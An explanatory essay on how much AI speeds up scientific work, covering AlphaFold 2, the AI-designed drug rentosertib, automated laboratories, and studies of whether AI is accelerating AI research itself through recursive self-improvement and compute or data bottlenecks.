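Proteins carry out most tasks in living cells. Each is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Reading the order of the amino acids is now cheap, but determining a single shape in the laboratory takes months or years. Biologists had tried for more than 50 years to predict the shape from the order alone. DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 can now do this for most proteins, with accuracy close to that of laboratory methods, and its makers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

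### How AlphaFold 2 works

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe the following procedure.

1. The program searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other. Pairs that change together are therefore a clue to which parts of the chain lie close to each other.
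2. A neural network builds a table of how each pair of amino acids is related in space. It compares the pairs in groups of three, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C.
3. A second network starts with all the amino acids at a single point and moves and turns them until they form a shape.
4. The program runs the result through the networks again, in four passes altogether, and estimates how reliable the position of each amino acid is.

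Every two years, a contest tests structure-prediction programs on proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best program's error was 2.8 ångströms. On 3,144 newer protein chains without a close match in the training data, AlphaFold 2's median error was 1.46 ångströms. AlphaFold 2's network takes about a minute on one graphics chip for a protein of 384 amino acids.

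### Eleven days of training on decades of experiments

AlphaFold 2 trained for about a week on 128 processor cores, and then for another four days on longer stretches of protein. It learned from structures that biologists have been depositing in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. According to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, the archive held just over 180,000 structures of more than 55,000 distinct proteins in 2021. AlphaFold 2 learned from somewhat fewer, because it used only those released by the end of April 2018. If each of the 55,000 proteins took one researcher six months, the archive represents 27,500 years of work.

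AlphaZero also went through thousands of years of experience in days, but it could generate that experience itself from the rules of chess. AlphaFold 2 could generate only part of its training data. An early version predicted the structures of about 356,000 other proteins, and DeepMind trained the final version on a mixture of its confident predictions and laboratory structures. This improved the accuracy considerably, but the early version had learned to predict shapes entirely from laboratory structures.

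The 11 days also exclude the time spent designing the program. DeepMind had entered an earlier AlphaFold in the 2018 contest and replaced it with a completely different model for 2020.

### What researchers did with the predictions

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reported that laboratory structures covered only 17 percent of the amino acids in human proteins. DeepMind and a European research institute have since released more than 200 million predicted structures for free. Google DeepMind's *Solving an extinction mystery* claims that these have saved up to a billion years of research. That works out to about five years for each structure, including the many that nobody would have spent that long studying.

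Studies of what researchers did after the release give a better idea of the effect. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared research on proteins that already had a laboratory structure with research on proteins that did not. If the lack of structures had been holding research back, work on the second group should have grown faster once the predictions appeared. It grew by 15 to 40 percent relative to work on the first group. Some of this increase may be research that moved from the first group to the second, rather than additional research.

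NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the data run from 2017 to 2024 and cover about 570,000 proteins, of which only 8 percent had a laboratory structure before AlphaFold 2. Laboratories kept determining structures at the same rate as before, and there is little evidence that they switched to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. They used the predictions as starting points for interpreting their own X-ray measurements. By the end of the period, more than half of the new structures without a known relative had started from a prediction.

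Hill and Stein found no such change in early drug research. Chemists did not test significantly more molecules against the proteins whose shapes had just become available, probably because biologists must first find out which of these proteins matter in a disease. The data end about three years after the release, so an effect on medicines may still come.

*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) used data on five million publications, patents and protein structures to compare researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology who had had similar careers. The AlphaFold group deposited 45 to 49 percent more protein structures determined in the laboratory, but published only 2.5 percent more papers. Google DeepMind supported the study. The Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, states that it kept full control of the methods and the report.

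The two findings about laboratory structures can both be true. Ambitious researchers with well-equipped laboratories may have adopted AlphaFold 2 first, and matching researchers by their past careers can't remove every such difference. The field's total doesn't depend on who adopted the program, so it is better evidence that laboratories have not become much faster.

The evidence is mixed on whether AlphaFold 2 has led researchers to explore new areas. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that its users deposited more unusual structures. Mohnen and Gans, two economists, found that structures showing new shapes of known proteins or new interactions became more common in the archive, while those from new protein families became rarer. If they are right, future programs will have more training data, but less of it will come from the least-known proteins.

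### What a predicted shape leaves out

AlphaFold 2 predicts the structure that is most likely to appear in the archive. It is much less accurate when it can find fewer than about 30 related sequences, or when a protein gets its shape mainly from contact with other proteins. According to Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, such programs also have trouble with flexible parts, such as the loops with which antibodies grip their targets. These loops vary greatly, and there are few laboratory examples of them. In one study that Ding cites, researchers used the newer AlphaFold 3 to screen designs for new proteins, and a substantial share of the designs that passed this screen failed in the laboratory.

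Even a perfect structure would not show whether blocking the protein helps a patient, whether a drug reaches the right organ or what else it does in the body. Researchers answer these questions through tests in cells, animals and finally people, which take up much of the time needed to develop a medicine.

### Rentosertib, from target to trial

Rentosertib, from the company Insilico Medicine, is further along in development than any other drug for which AI both selected the target and designed the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually spreads through the lungs. Existing drugs can slow the disease but not reverse it. According to the company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), one AI program selected the target, a protein called TNIK, and another designed a molecule to block it. The leader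 of the trial says that nobody had connected TNIK with fibrosis before.

Insilico reported taking 18 months to get from discovery to a preclinical candidate, the molecule a company selects for the safety tests that precede human trials. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a usual time of at least five to six years. The threefold gain is approximate because the usual time is a general industry figure, not that of a second team working on the same disease.

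Early trials in patients gave encouraging results. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports on a 12-week trial of 71 patients in China. At the end, those who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. But the patients were divided among several treatments, so each group was small, and 12 weeks is a short time in a chronic disease.

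The first patient in Phase III, the large trial that should settle the question, received a dose in September 2026. The trial aims to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China, treat them for 52 weeks and compare how much lung capacity they lose in a year. The trial's leader told Insilico Medicine (2026) that approval would come three to four years after the start of Phase III if all goes well.

### What a faster discovery stage saves

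These durations are enough for a rough calculation with Amdahl's law. At least 3.6 years passed between the choice of the molecule and Phase III, because the US drug regulator granted rentosertib a special status for rare diseases in February 2023. The table uses the middle of each range and assumes that trials take the same time however a company finds the drug.

| Stage (years) | Usual discovery | Rentosertib | Ten times faster than usual | Instant discovery |
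|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery to chosen molecule | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Chosen molecule to Phase III | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Phase III to approval | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Total | 12.6 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Speed-up of the whole | 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Discovery takes up 44 percent of the usual total time, so making it ten times faster makes the whole process only about 1.6 times faster. Insilico has already achieved most of that gain with rentosertib. Cutting its 18 months by another factor of ten would save about 16 months out of 8.6 years. The real gains are probably smaller, because 3.6 years is a minimum. If the middle stage took two years longer, making discovery ten times faster would make the whole process only 1.5 times faster.

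The table also assumes that the first molecule works. Suppose a company tests molecules one after another and each has a one in ten chance of success. It will need to test ten on average. If AI raised the chance to one in five, the average would fall to five, and the company would avoid years of failed trials. Choosing better molecules could therefore save much more time than choosing them faster. One drug that has not finished its trials can't show whether AI chooses better molecules.

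### Kelly's argument against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly generalised this difficulty in 2008. In The Technium's *Thinkism*, he used "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagined an AI more intelligent than any person appearing one day in 2045, and said that "not much" would happen the day after.

Kelly argued that people who expect instant breakthroughs confuse intelligence with work. Nobody can find out how cells age by reading everything biologists have written, because the literature lacks the necessary observations. Physicists who were a thousand times smarter would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a cell's metabolism doesn't speed up when the researcher thinks faster. A simulated cell can run faster, but researchers have to test the simulation against real cells,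 and those tests can go only as fast as the cells do. Without experiments, Kelly concluded, an intelligence "can have thoughts but not results". He accepted that AI would speed up science and produce questions that no person would think of.

One of the scenarios Kelly rejected begins with an AI that solves protein folding for artificial proteins in a few hours and orders the proteins by email. AlphaFold 2 partly supports him, since it could not have learned to predict shapes without decades of laboratory work. But once that work existed, a program could use it to predict the shapes of millions of proteins that nobody had examined. Existing data can therefore contain many more answers than people have found in them, and Kelly gives this too little weight.

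### Which waits a faster thinker can shorten

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also begins with this point. It accepts that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but argues that they can reduce the waiting by thinking harder, which lets them get more out of old observations, find quicker tests and run many tests at once. The table applies these three ideas to medicine.

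| Way to save time | Waits it can shorten | Waits that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of old observations | Finding a target, predicting a protein's shape | Learning how people respond to a new molecule |
| Faster tests | Waiting for deaths or relapses, if an earlier sign predicts them | Showing that the earlier sign does predict them |
| Many tests at once | Screening molecules, enrolling patients | The growth of each cell, the treatment of each patient |

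The site's example of old observations is an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which general relativity explained and Newton's theory could not. Astronomers first tested general relativity on new data later, during the eclipse of 1919. In Ding's example from chemistry, researchers used machine learning to search about 22,000 old laboratory records for reactions that nobody had noticed. They found some, then did experiments to confirm them. Old records can't contain the effects of a molecule that nobody has taken, although records of similar molecules may help to predict them.

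Medicine already relies heavily on faster tests. The rentosertib trial measures lung capacity, which changes sooner than the number of deaths. A blood test might show results even sooner, but doctors would first have to follow patients long enough to show that it predicts their health. They would have to do this only once for each kind of test, so the total time saved could grow with every later trial.

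Running a trial at many sites at once shortens enrolment but not treatment. The 47 centres can enrol 320 patients much sooner than one hospital could, but each patient still takes the drug for 52 weeks, because treating 52 groups for a week each would not show what a year of treatment does. A more effective drug also shortens only enrolment, because the number of patients required falls with the square of the effect. If the effect is twice as large, about 80 patients are enough instead of 320.

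The site also suggests skipping some tests by building a device that works whichever of the ten best guesses is right. Engineers did something similar when they gave GPS satellites two clock settings, one with Einstein's correction and one without. But doctors can't safely treat a patient for ten possible causes at once, because the drugs may be harmful or interfere with one another.

The Human Genome Project, which determined the order of the chemical letters in human DNA, is the site's main evidence that clever people can remove bottlenecks. Its planners expected it to take 15 years, but it finished two years early. Researchers did most of the work in the last two years, using better methods and machines. Even with this fast finish, the project took only 13 percent less time than planned. Reading DNA also doesn't require waiting for a disease to run its course, so better machines could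 speed up nearly all of it.

### Automated laboratories

The most direct way to shorten experiments is to let machines run them. In an automated laboratory, a program chooses an experiment, robots carry it out and the program uses the result to choose the next one. Ding, writing in November 2026, describes several, including SAMPLE, which designs proteins, has them made and measured, and revises its designs. Another, Clio, mixes and tests liquids for batteries.

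Much of the gain in speed so far comes from doing more at once. One robotic chemist that Hebenstreit and colleagues discuss did 688 experiments in eight days. A person would have needed half a working day for each, or 344 days in all, so the robot was about 43 times faster. But it handled 16 samples at a time and worked around the clock. If it always ran full batches, each batch took about four and a half hours, roughly as long as a person needs for one experiment.

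A machine can sometimes also shorten a single step. An automated materials laboratory cut its sample heating time from between two and six hours to ten minutes. Chemists can often speed up a reaction with a hotter furnace or a stronger catalyst, but cells die if conditions differ too much from those they are used to.

AI and automation speed up whole projects less than single steps. Ordinary methods of protein engineering take six to twelve months, and a project that used AI and automated testing still took six, partly because materials had to be shipped. Its designers think better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks.

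Automation can also produce the data that programs such as AlphaFold lack. In one project that Ding cites, researchers made about 776,000 measurements of how stable folded proteins are, all under the same conditions. Failed experiments are useful too, though journals seldom publish them. A model trained on a laboratory's old records, including failures, recommended conditions for making new materials. Those conditions worked 89 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the conditions that experienced chemists chose.

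Ding expects evaluation and physical feedback to become the main bottleneck as AI makes ideas easier to generate, much as DeBardeleben argued about validation. He proposes connecting automated laboratories so that a surprising result in one can prompt an experiment in another. This is still a plan, and automated laboratories now mostly work alone, each limited by its own equipment.

### From two times faster to a hundred

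Hebenstreit and colleagues tried to estimate how much general-purpose AI could speed up a whole biomedical project. They applied the reasoning of Amdahl's law, treating the time spent waiting for biological processes as the part that machines can't speed up.

Their example is a three-year project, about as long as a doctorate. It has 24 months of mostly mental work, nine months of laboratory work and three months of waiting for things to grow or develop. They assume that current AI can double the speed of the mental and laboratory work, and that a future AI could make the mental work 100 times faster and the laboratory work 25 times faster.

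| Months | Mental work | Laboratory work | Biological waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 24 | 9 | 3 | 36 |
| Current AI | 12 | 4.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| Future AI, mental work only | 0.24 | 9 | 3 | 12.2 |
| Future AI, both kinds of work | 0.24 | 0.36 | 3 | 3.6 |

In the last row, the project is ten times faster, and biological waiting takes up 83 percent of the remaining time. This result depends heavily on the biological waiting lasting three months. If it lasted a year, the project would shrink from 45 months to 12.6, making it about 3.6 times faster.

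Hebenstreit and colleagues based the factors of 2, 25 and 100 on 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either below three or well above ten, so they chose round numbers to represent the two groups. These factors don't measure the speed-up of whole projects, and many of the high values come from single tasks. For example, one AI system took eight minutes to write an encyclopedia-style article, a task for which human editors report needing 10 to 40 hours. Other values come from companies' own data, from projections or, in one case, from a student's account of using robots to repeat years of work in a week. Successes are also more likely to be published. The factor of two for current AI is reasonably cautious, but the higher factors reflect favourable cases rather than what a typical laboratory should expect.

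Eight senior biomedical researchers then judged the high factors against projects they had led, which had taken six years on average, twice as long as the example. Seven of the eight thought the factors were too high for carrying out experiments, and seven thought the same about generating hypotheses. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought the factors were too high there too. One researcher pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another that a study of effects after three months has to last three months. Eight people are too few to represent a field, and they may underestimate tools they have not used, but their doubts about experiments match the record of rentosertib.

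The eight researchers were more hopeful about paperwork. About half considered the high factors plausible for ethics approval and for writing manuscripts. Ethics approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spends only about six hours on a paper per round. These delays aren't biological, so institutions could shorten them if they trusted AI with part of the work, though that trust may develop slowly. All eight researchers regarded the time scientists need to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit on progress.

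### A century of biology in five to ten years

The field's best-known forecast is more optimistic. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei estimated that powerful AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. He did not expect it to happen in months, because the physical world and human institutions cause delays that intelligence can't remove.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* uses Amdahl's law to interpret Amodei's estimate. If 90 percent of scientific work is routine and AI makes it almost instant, the other 10 percent limits the overall speedup to tenfold, so a century of work would take ten years. To finish in five years, AI would have to do 95 percent of the work. Jacky Liang, who wrote the paper, assumed these shares and did not measure them, so the agreement with Amodei's figures doesn't confirm his estimate.

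In Liang's account, the slow part is a chain of new insights, each building on the results of the one before, so more copies of an AI can't shorten it. He grants that an AI that could have such insights itself, and thought 100 times faster than a person, might get through a year's worth in a few days. Waiting for experiments, which Liang leaves out of his model, would then matter most. He expects this wait to dominate in drug discovery, since trials would take years even if an AI designed the perfect drug in seconds.

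Even if everything goes well, rentosertib will have taken at least seven years to get from a chosen molecule to approval. At that pace, a drug that an AI designed on the first day of a five-year burst of progress would still be in trials when the burst ended. In a ten-year burst, only drugs designed in the first three years would reach patients before it ended. A century's worth of knowledge about cells and proteins could plausibly arrive within Amodei's range, but a century's worth of medicines would also require much shorter trials.

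## AI research and software development

A biologist has to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond, but an AI researcher can run nearly all of her experiments on computers. Her results can also make the next AI system better at research. If AI speeds up this work, the resulting systems may speed it up further, which is why forecasts of AI depend so heavily on this field. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

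Faster research may not bring faster progress when improvements become harder to find. If AI doubles the speed of a company's research but the next improvement is three times as hard to find, finding it will take 50% longer than finding the last one did.

### When the loop accelerates

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs.

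1. People and AI systems find better ways to train models.
2. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, so reaching a given level of ability takes less compute.
3. With the same chips, the company can now train a more capable model.
4. The new model adds to the company's research effort, and the cycle repeats.

The loop accelerates by itself if

r × c × e > 1

Here r is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by one percent. It is low when good ideas are hard to find. The number c measures how much capability rises with efficiency, and e measures how much research effort rises with capability. Capability means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale.

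Cunningham and colleagues estimated r and c from past data. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. They put c at about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven index points (6.5 × ln 3). For the product to exceed 1, e must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional index point would have to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

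Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence about e, the productivity gain from each index point, so they made a rough estimate from a survey. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 index points more than its leading model of February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so they conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration.

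Suppose a company triples its algorithmic efficiency in a year. Its models gain about seven points, and at 9 percent per point, that makes its research effort about 1.9 times as large. In the past, tripling efficiency again the next year took three times the effort, so the company can keep up the pace only by adding people and chips to cover the shortfall.

The 15 percent threshold depends on uncertain estimates of past progress. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates that efficiency has grown 3.5-fold or tenfold a year.

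| Assumption about past progress | r | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency tripled every year (their choice) | 1 | 15% |
| It grew 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| It grew tenfold | 2.1 | 7% |
| It tripled, but would have grown half as fast without larger training runs | 0.5 | 31% |

The 9 percent figure, which would already be enough if the tenfold estimate is right, is probably too high. Anthropic expects that its staff overestimated their gains, and their work is only part of the research effort, since experiments also need chips. By one estimate, researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training a model. If people contribute a third of the research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 percent per index point.

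Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion therefore looks reasonable for early 2026, but it may not hold for long. They expect e to rise because recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones did. They also warn that an acceleration could be brief. If AI improves only one of two parts of training, the other part soon accounts for nearly all of the resources used, as in Amdahl's law. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

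### From a 52-fold speed-up to less than a doubling

The most impressive measurements come from single tasks. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

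Anthropic points out in a footnote that the 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the obvious waste from the code that trains Claude, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times faster. The task also has a fixed goal and an automatic score, like the problems that AlphaEvolve works on, so the model doesn't have to decide what is worth improving.

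Anthropic measures its overall pace of progress by scoring each model on its own version of the Epoch index, fitting a straight line to its best models' scores over time, and checking whether new models lie above the line. A comment under *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (a document the company publishes about the model's abilities and risks). The line rose by about 13.6 points a year, and Opus 4.7 was one point above it, within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was a larger jump, but Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than to help from AI.

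By this kind of measure, AI had a far smaller effect on the whole company than on the training code. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. The card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Both the 52-fold result and the September finding come from Anthropic itself.

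### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, followed an 11-week investigation that drew on company data, including scores for unreleased models, and on interviews with staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to the article, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

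The finding contradicts the September card less than it seems to. If AI accounts for just over half of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.5, and if it accounts for all of the increase, by a factor of 1.9. Both are below a doubling, though the confidence interval allows for more. METR also had scores from newer internal models. The result doesn't show that the loop now sustains itself either, because Cunningham and colleagues' condition for that excludes any growth in staff and chips.

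METR's staff figures are harder to interpret. In informal polls and interviews, people who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, about twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort had also doubled, the loop would meet the 15 percent threshold as long as the newer model scored no more than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. If people contribute only a third of the effort, the limit would be 1.5 points.

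A company whose staff were really 12 times as productive would probably have sped up by more than a factor of 1.9, unless something else held it back. People may overestimate the benefit, or AI may help most with work that wasn't the main limit on progress. Human researchers still direct the work at Anthropic, and most of the gain comes from using AI as an assistant. METR expects fully autonomous contributions to become more important soon.

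People outside Anthropic can't check much of this, because the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which he agreed with many of the conclusions, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, and promised that the company would do its own analysis.

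METR and Anthropic also disagree about when the acceleration became serious. In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold, but agrees that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low.

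### More agents, more code and fewer finished products

Measures of activity tend to grow much faster than measures of results. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent workday is eight hours of running time, so this comes to about 25 hours of agent time per human workday, slightly more than one agent running around the clock would supply. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time.

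Running time doesn't measure what the agents achieved. In the six months to July, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. They leave out some agent use and count everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who maintain its computers. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power by then, which may explain part of the rise. As DeBardeleben notes, higher throughput doesn't necessarily mean faster scientific progress.

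In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the merged code. Anthropic says the factor of eight almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their value. People can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so Anthropic now has Claude review every change first. Judging by a test on past changes, such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of Anthropic's website.

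Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent, but software releases by only 30 percent. Amdahl's law shows how this can happen. If coding took up about 36 percent of the original work and became 2.8 times as fast, with everything else unchanged, releases would become 1.3 times as frequent. The rest of the work would include deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing that it is ready. This is only an illustration, because 180 percent was the largest gain they found, and coding speed may not rise in proportion to coding activity.

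Research can be technically complete and still fail to answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions to work on. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who did the original work rejected their results. The study covered only two cases, so it can't show how often agents fail this way, but it suggests that a company could automate the engineering and still depend on people to recognise a good result.

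Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement directly. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed its models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. This copy preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 in 51 percent of cases, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, in 64 percent.

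Cunningham and colleagues list this result among the evidence for acceleration, but Anthropic had chosen moments when people did badly. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. The models are getting better at noticing mistakes, but they don't yet match good researchers at their best. At OpenAI, too, very little of the agents' output is high-level planning.

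### Whether more ideas need more chips

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If AI made thinking a thousand times faster, researchers might have a thousand times as many ideas to test on the same chips.

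The effect depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe this with the formula

effort = (½ × T^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where T is the amount of thinking, E is the computing power for experiments, and ρ is higher the more easily one can replace the other. The table shows how much research effort grows if thinking becomes more plentiful and the number of chips stays the same.

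| Increase in thinking | Hard to replace experiments (ρ = −1) | In between (ρ close to 0) | Easy to replace experiments (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

In the first case, the formula is Amdahl's law with half of the work sped up, so the overall speed can never more than double. In the last case, chips make little difference.

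In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing to try to find out which case is closest to the truth. If companies use many more chips in place of researchers when researchers become more expensive, then each can replace the other fairly easily. The results were inconclusive, as Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now say.

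OpenAI's recent experience shows that chips are scarce. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to them in one kind of training fell by 59 percent. Researchers soon put more chips to work on other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. They evidently had more experiments in mind than chips to run them on. But we can't tell from this how valuable the extra experiments were, or whether better thinking could have made some of them unnecessary.

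A defender of fast acceleration can reply that better methods also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If algorithmic efficiency triples, researchers can train three times as many models of the same ability. A model that speeds up training code, as Mythos Preview did, has the same effect. This reply works well as long as researchers can learn what they need from small models.

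Many past improvements, however, helped only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that training methods have improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Over five years, these rates compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold. An appendix to the paper gives a formula for an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more chips.

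This is the most serious obstacle to an acceleration driven by software alone. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argues that such an acceleration is likely to survive other bottlenecks, but even he accepts that this one "could very plausibly block" it. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Anthropic also kept adding computing power throughout, so its progress isn't evidence of what would happen with a fixed number of chips.

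Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power to see which shortage slows their work more. Since that would be expensive, companies could use AI agents in place of the additional staff. They could also ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both.

### Whether a lack of data would stop the acceleration

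Current models need far more examples than people to learn a skill, so data could run short before chips do. Davidson responds to this concern in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026). His five-step argument starts at the point where a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers.

1. Software progress doesn't require more and more data, because it consists of getting the same ability from less compute and less data.
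2. Better data will be harder to obtain once AI surpasses the best experts, but AI can produce it.
3. Newly invented techniques will have no written record to learn from, but AI can create one.
4. These difficulties slow every round of progress by about the same proportion, so each round still takes less time than the one before.
5. AI researchers will eventually find a way of learning that needs as few examples as people do, and it will also work outside AI research.

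The first step holds for experiments, since researchers can reuse the same data. It is less certain as an account of past progress. Davidson thinks it quite plausible that much of what researchers measure as better software is really better data. A large part of the argument therefore depends on the second step.

So far, companies have improved their data mainly by collecting more of what people already know, but they cannot collect work that is better than the best human work. AlphaZero got past this limit through self-play, and Davidson points out that it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. This is true of much programming and mathematics, but less true of choosing a research question, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

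The third and most original step is that AI systems might match people on the techniques they inherited and then fall behind again on the ones they invented. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the network design that most of them use, from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. If an AI system invents a replacement, the next model will have only a few papers by its predecessor to learn from. A human expert could learn a good deal from these, but a model that needs many examples could not.

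Davidson calls this burden a "paradigm tax". A company could respond in three ways, each of which slows progress. It could have AI write millions of varied examples of the new technique in use, although models often learn less from such material than from human writing. It could also look for training methods that need fewer examples, or avoid promising techniques that would take too many resources to teach.

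Whether progress still accelerates depends on the fourth step. Suppose four rounds of progress would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months if there were no shortage of data.

| Round | No shortage | Each round takes 50% longer | Each round takes 3 months longer | The slowdown doubles every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 | 15 | 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 18 |

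Davidson's conclusion holds in the second column of figures, where each round takes half as long as the one before. If each new technique instead takes a fixed time to write up and teach, no round can take less than three months. If the slowdown doubles every round, there is no acceleration. This could happen if each invention builds on earlier ones that are also missing from the human record.

He responds that the delay caused by the lack of data should disappear once AI systems learn well from few examples. He would be surprised if the lack of data made the whole acceleration take more than twice as long. This estimate is a judgement, since nobody has yet observed a model learning a major technique that AI invented.

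For the fifth step, Davidson distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go, and the Transformer, originally designed for text, also worked for images and sound, so a good method can be useful far beyond the task it was developed for. But AlphaZero's method moved only between games with exact rules. The way people learn shows that learning from few examples is possible, but not that AI systems will soon find out how to do it. Davidson is unsure whether training a model from scratch will ever need as little data as a person does, so he also relies on in-context learning, artificial data and entirely new approaches.

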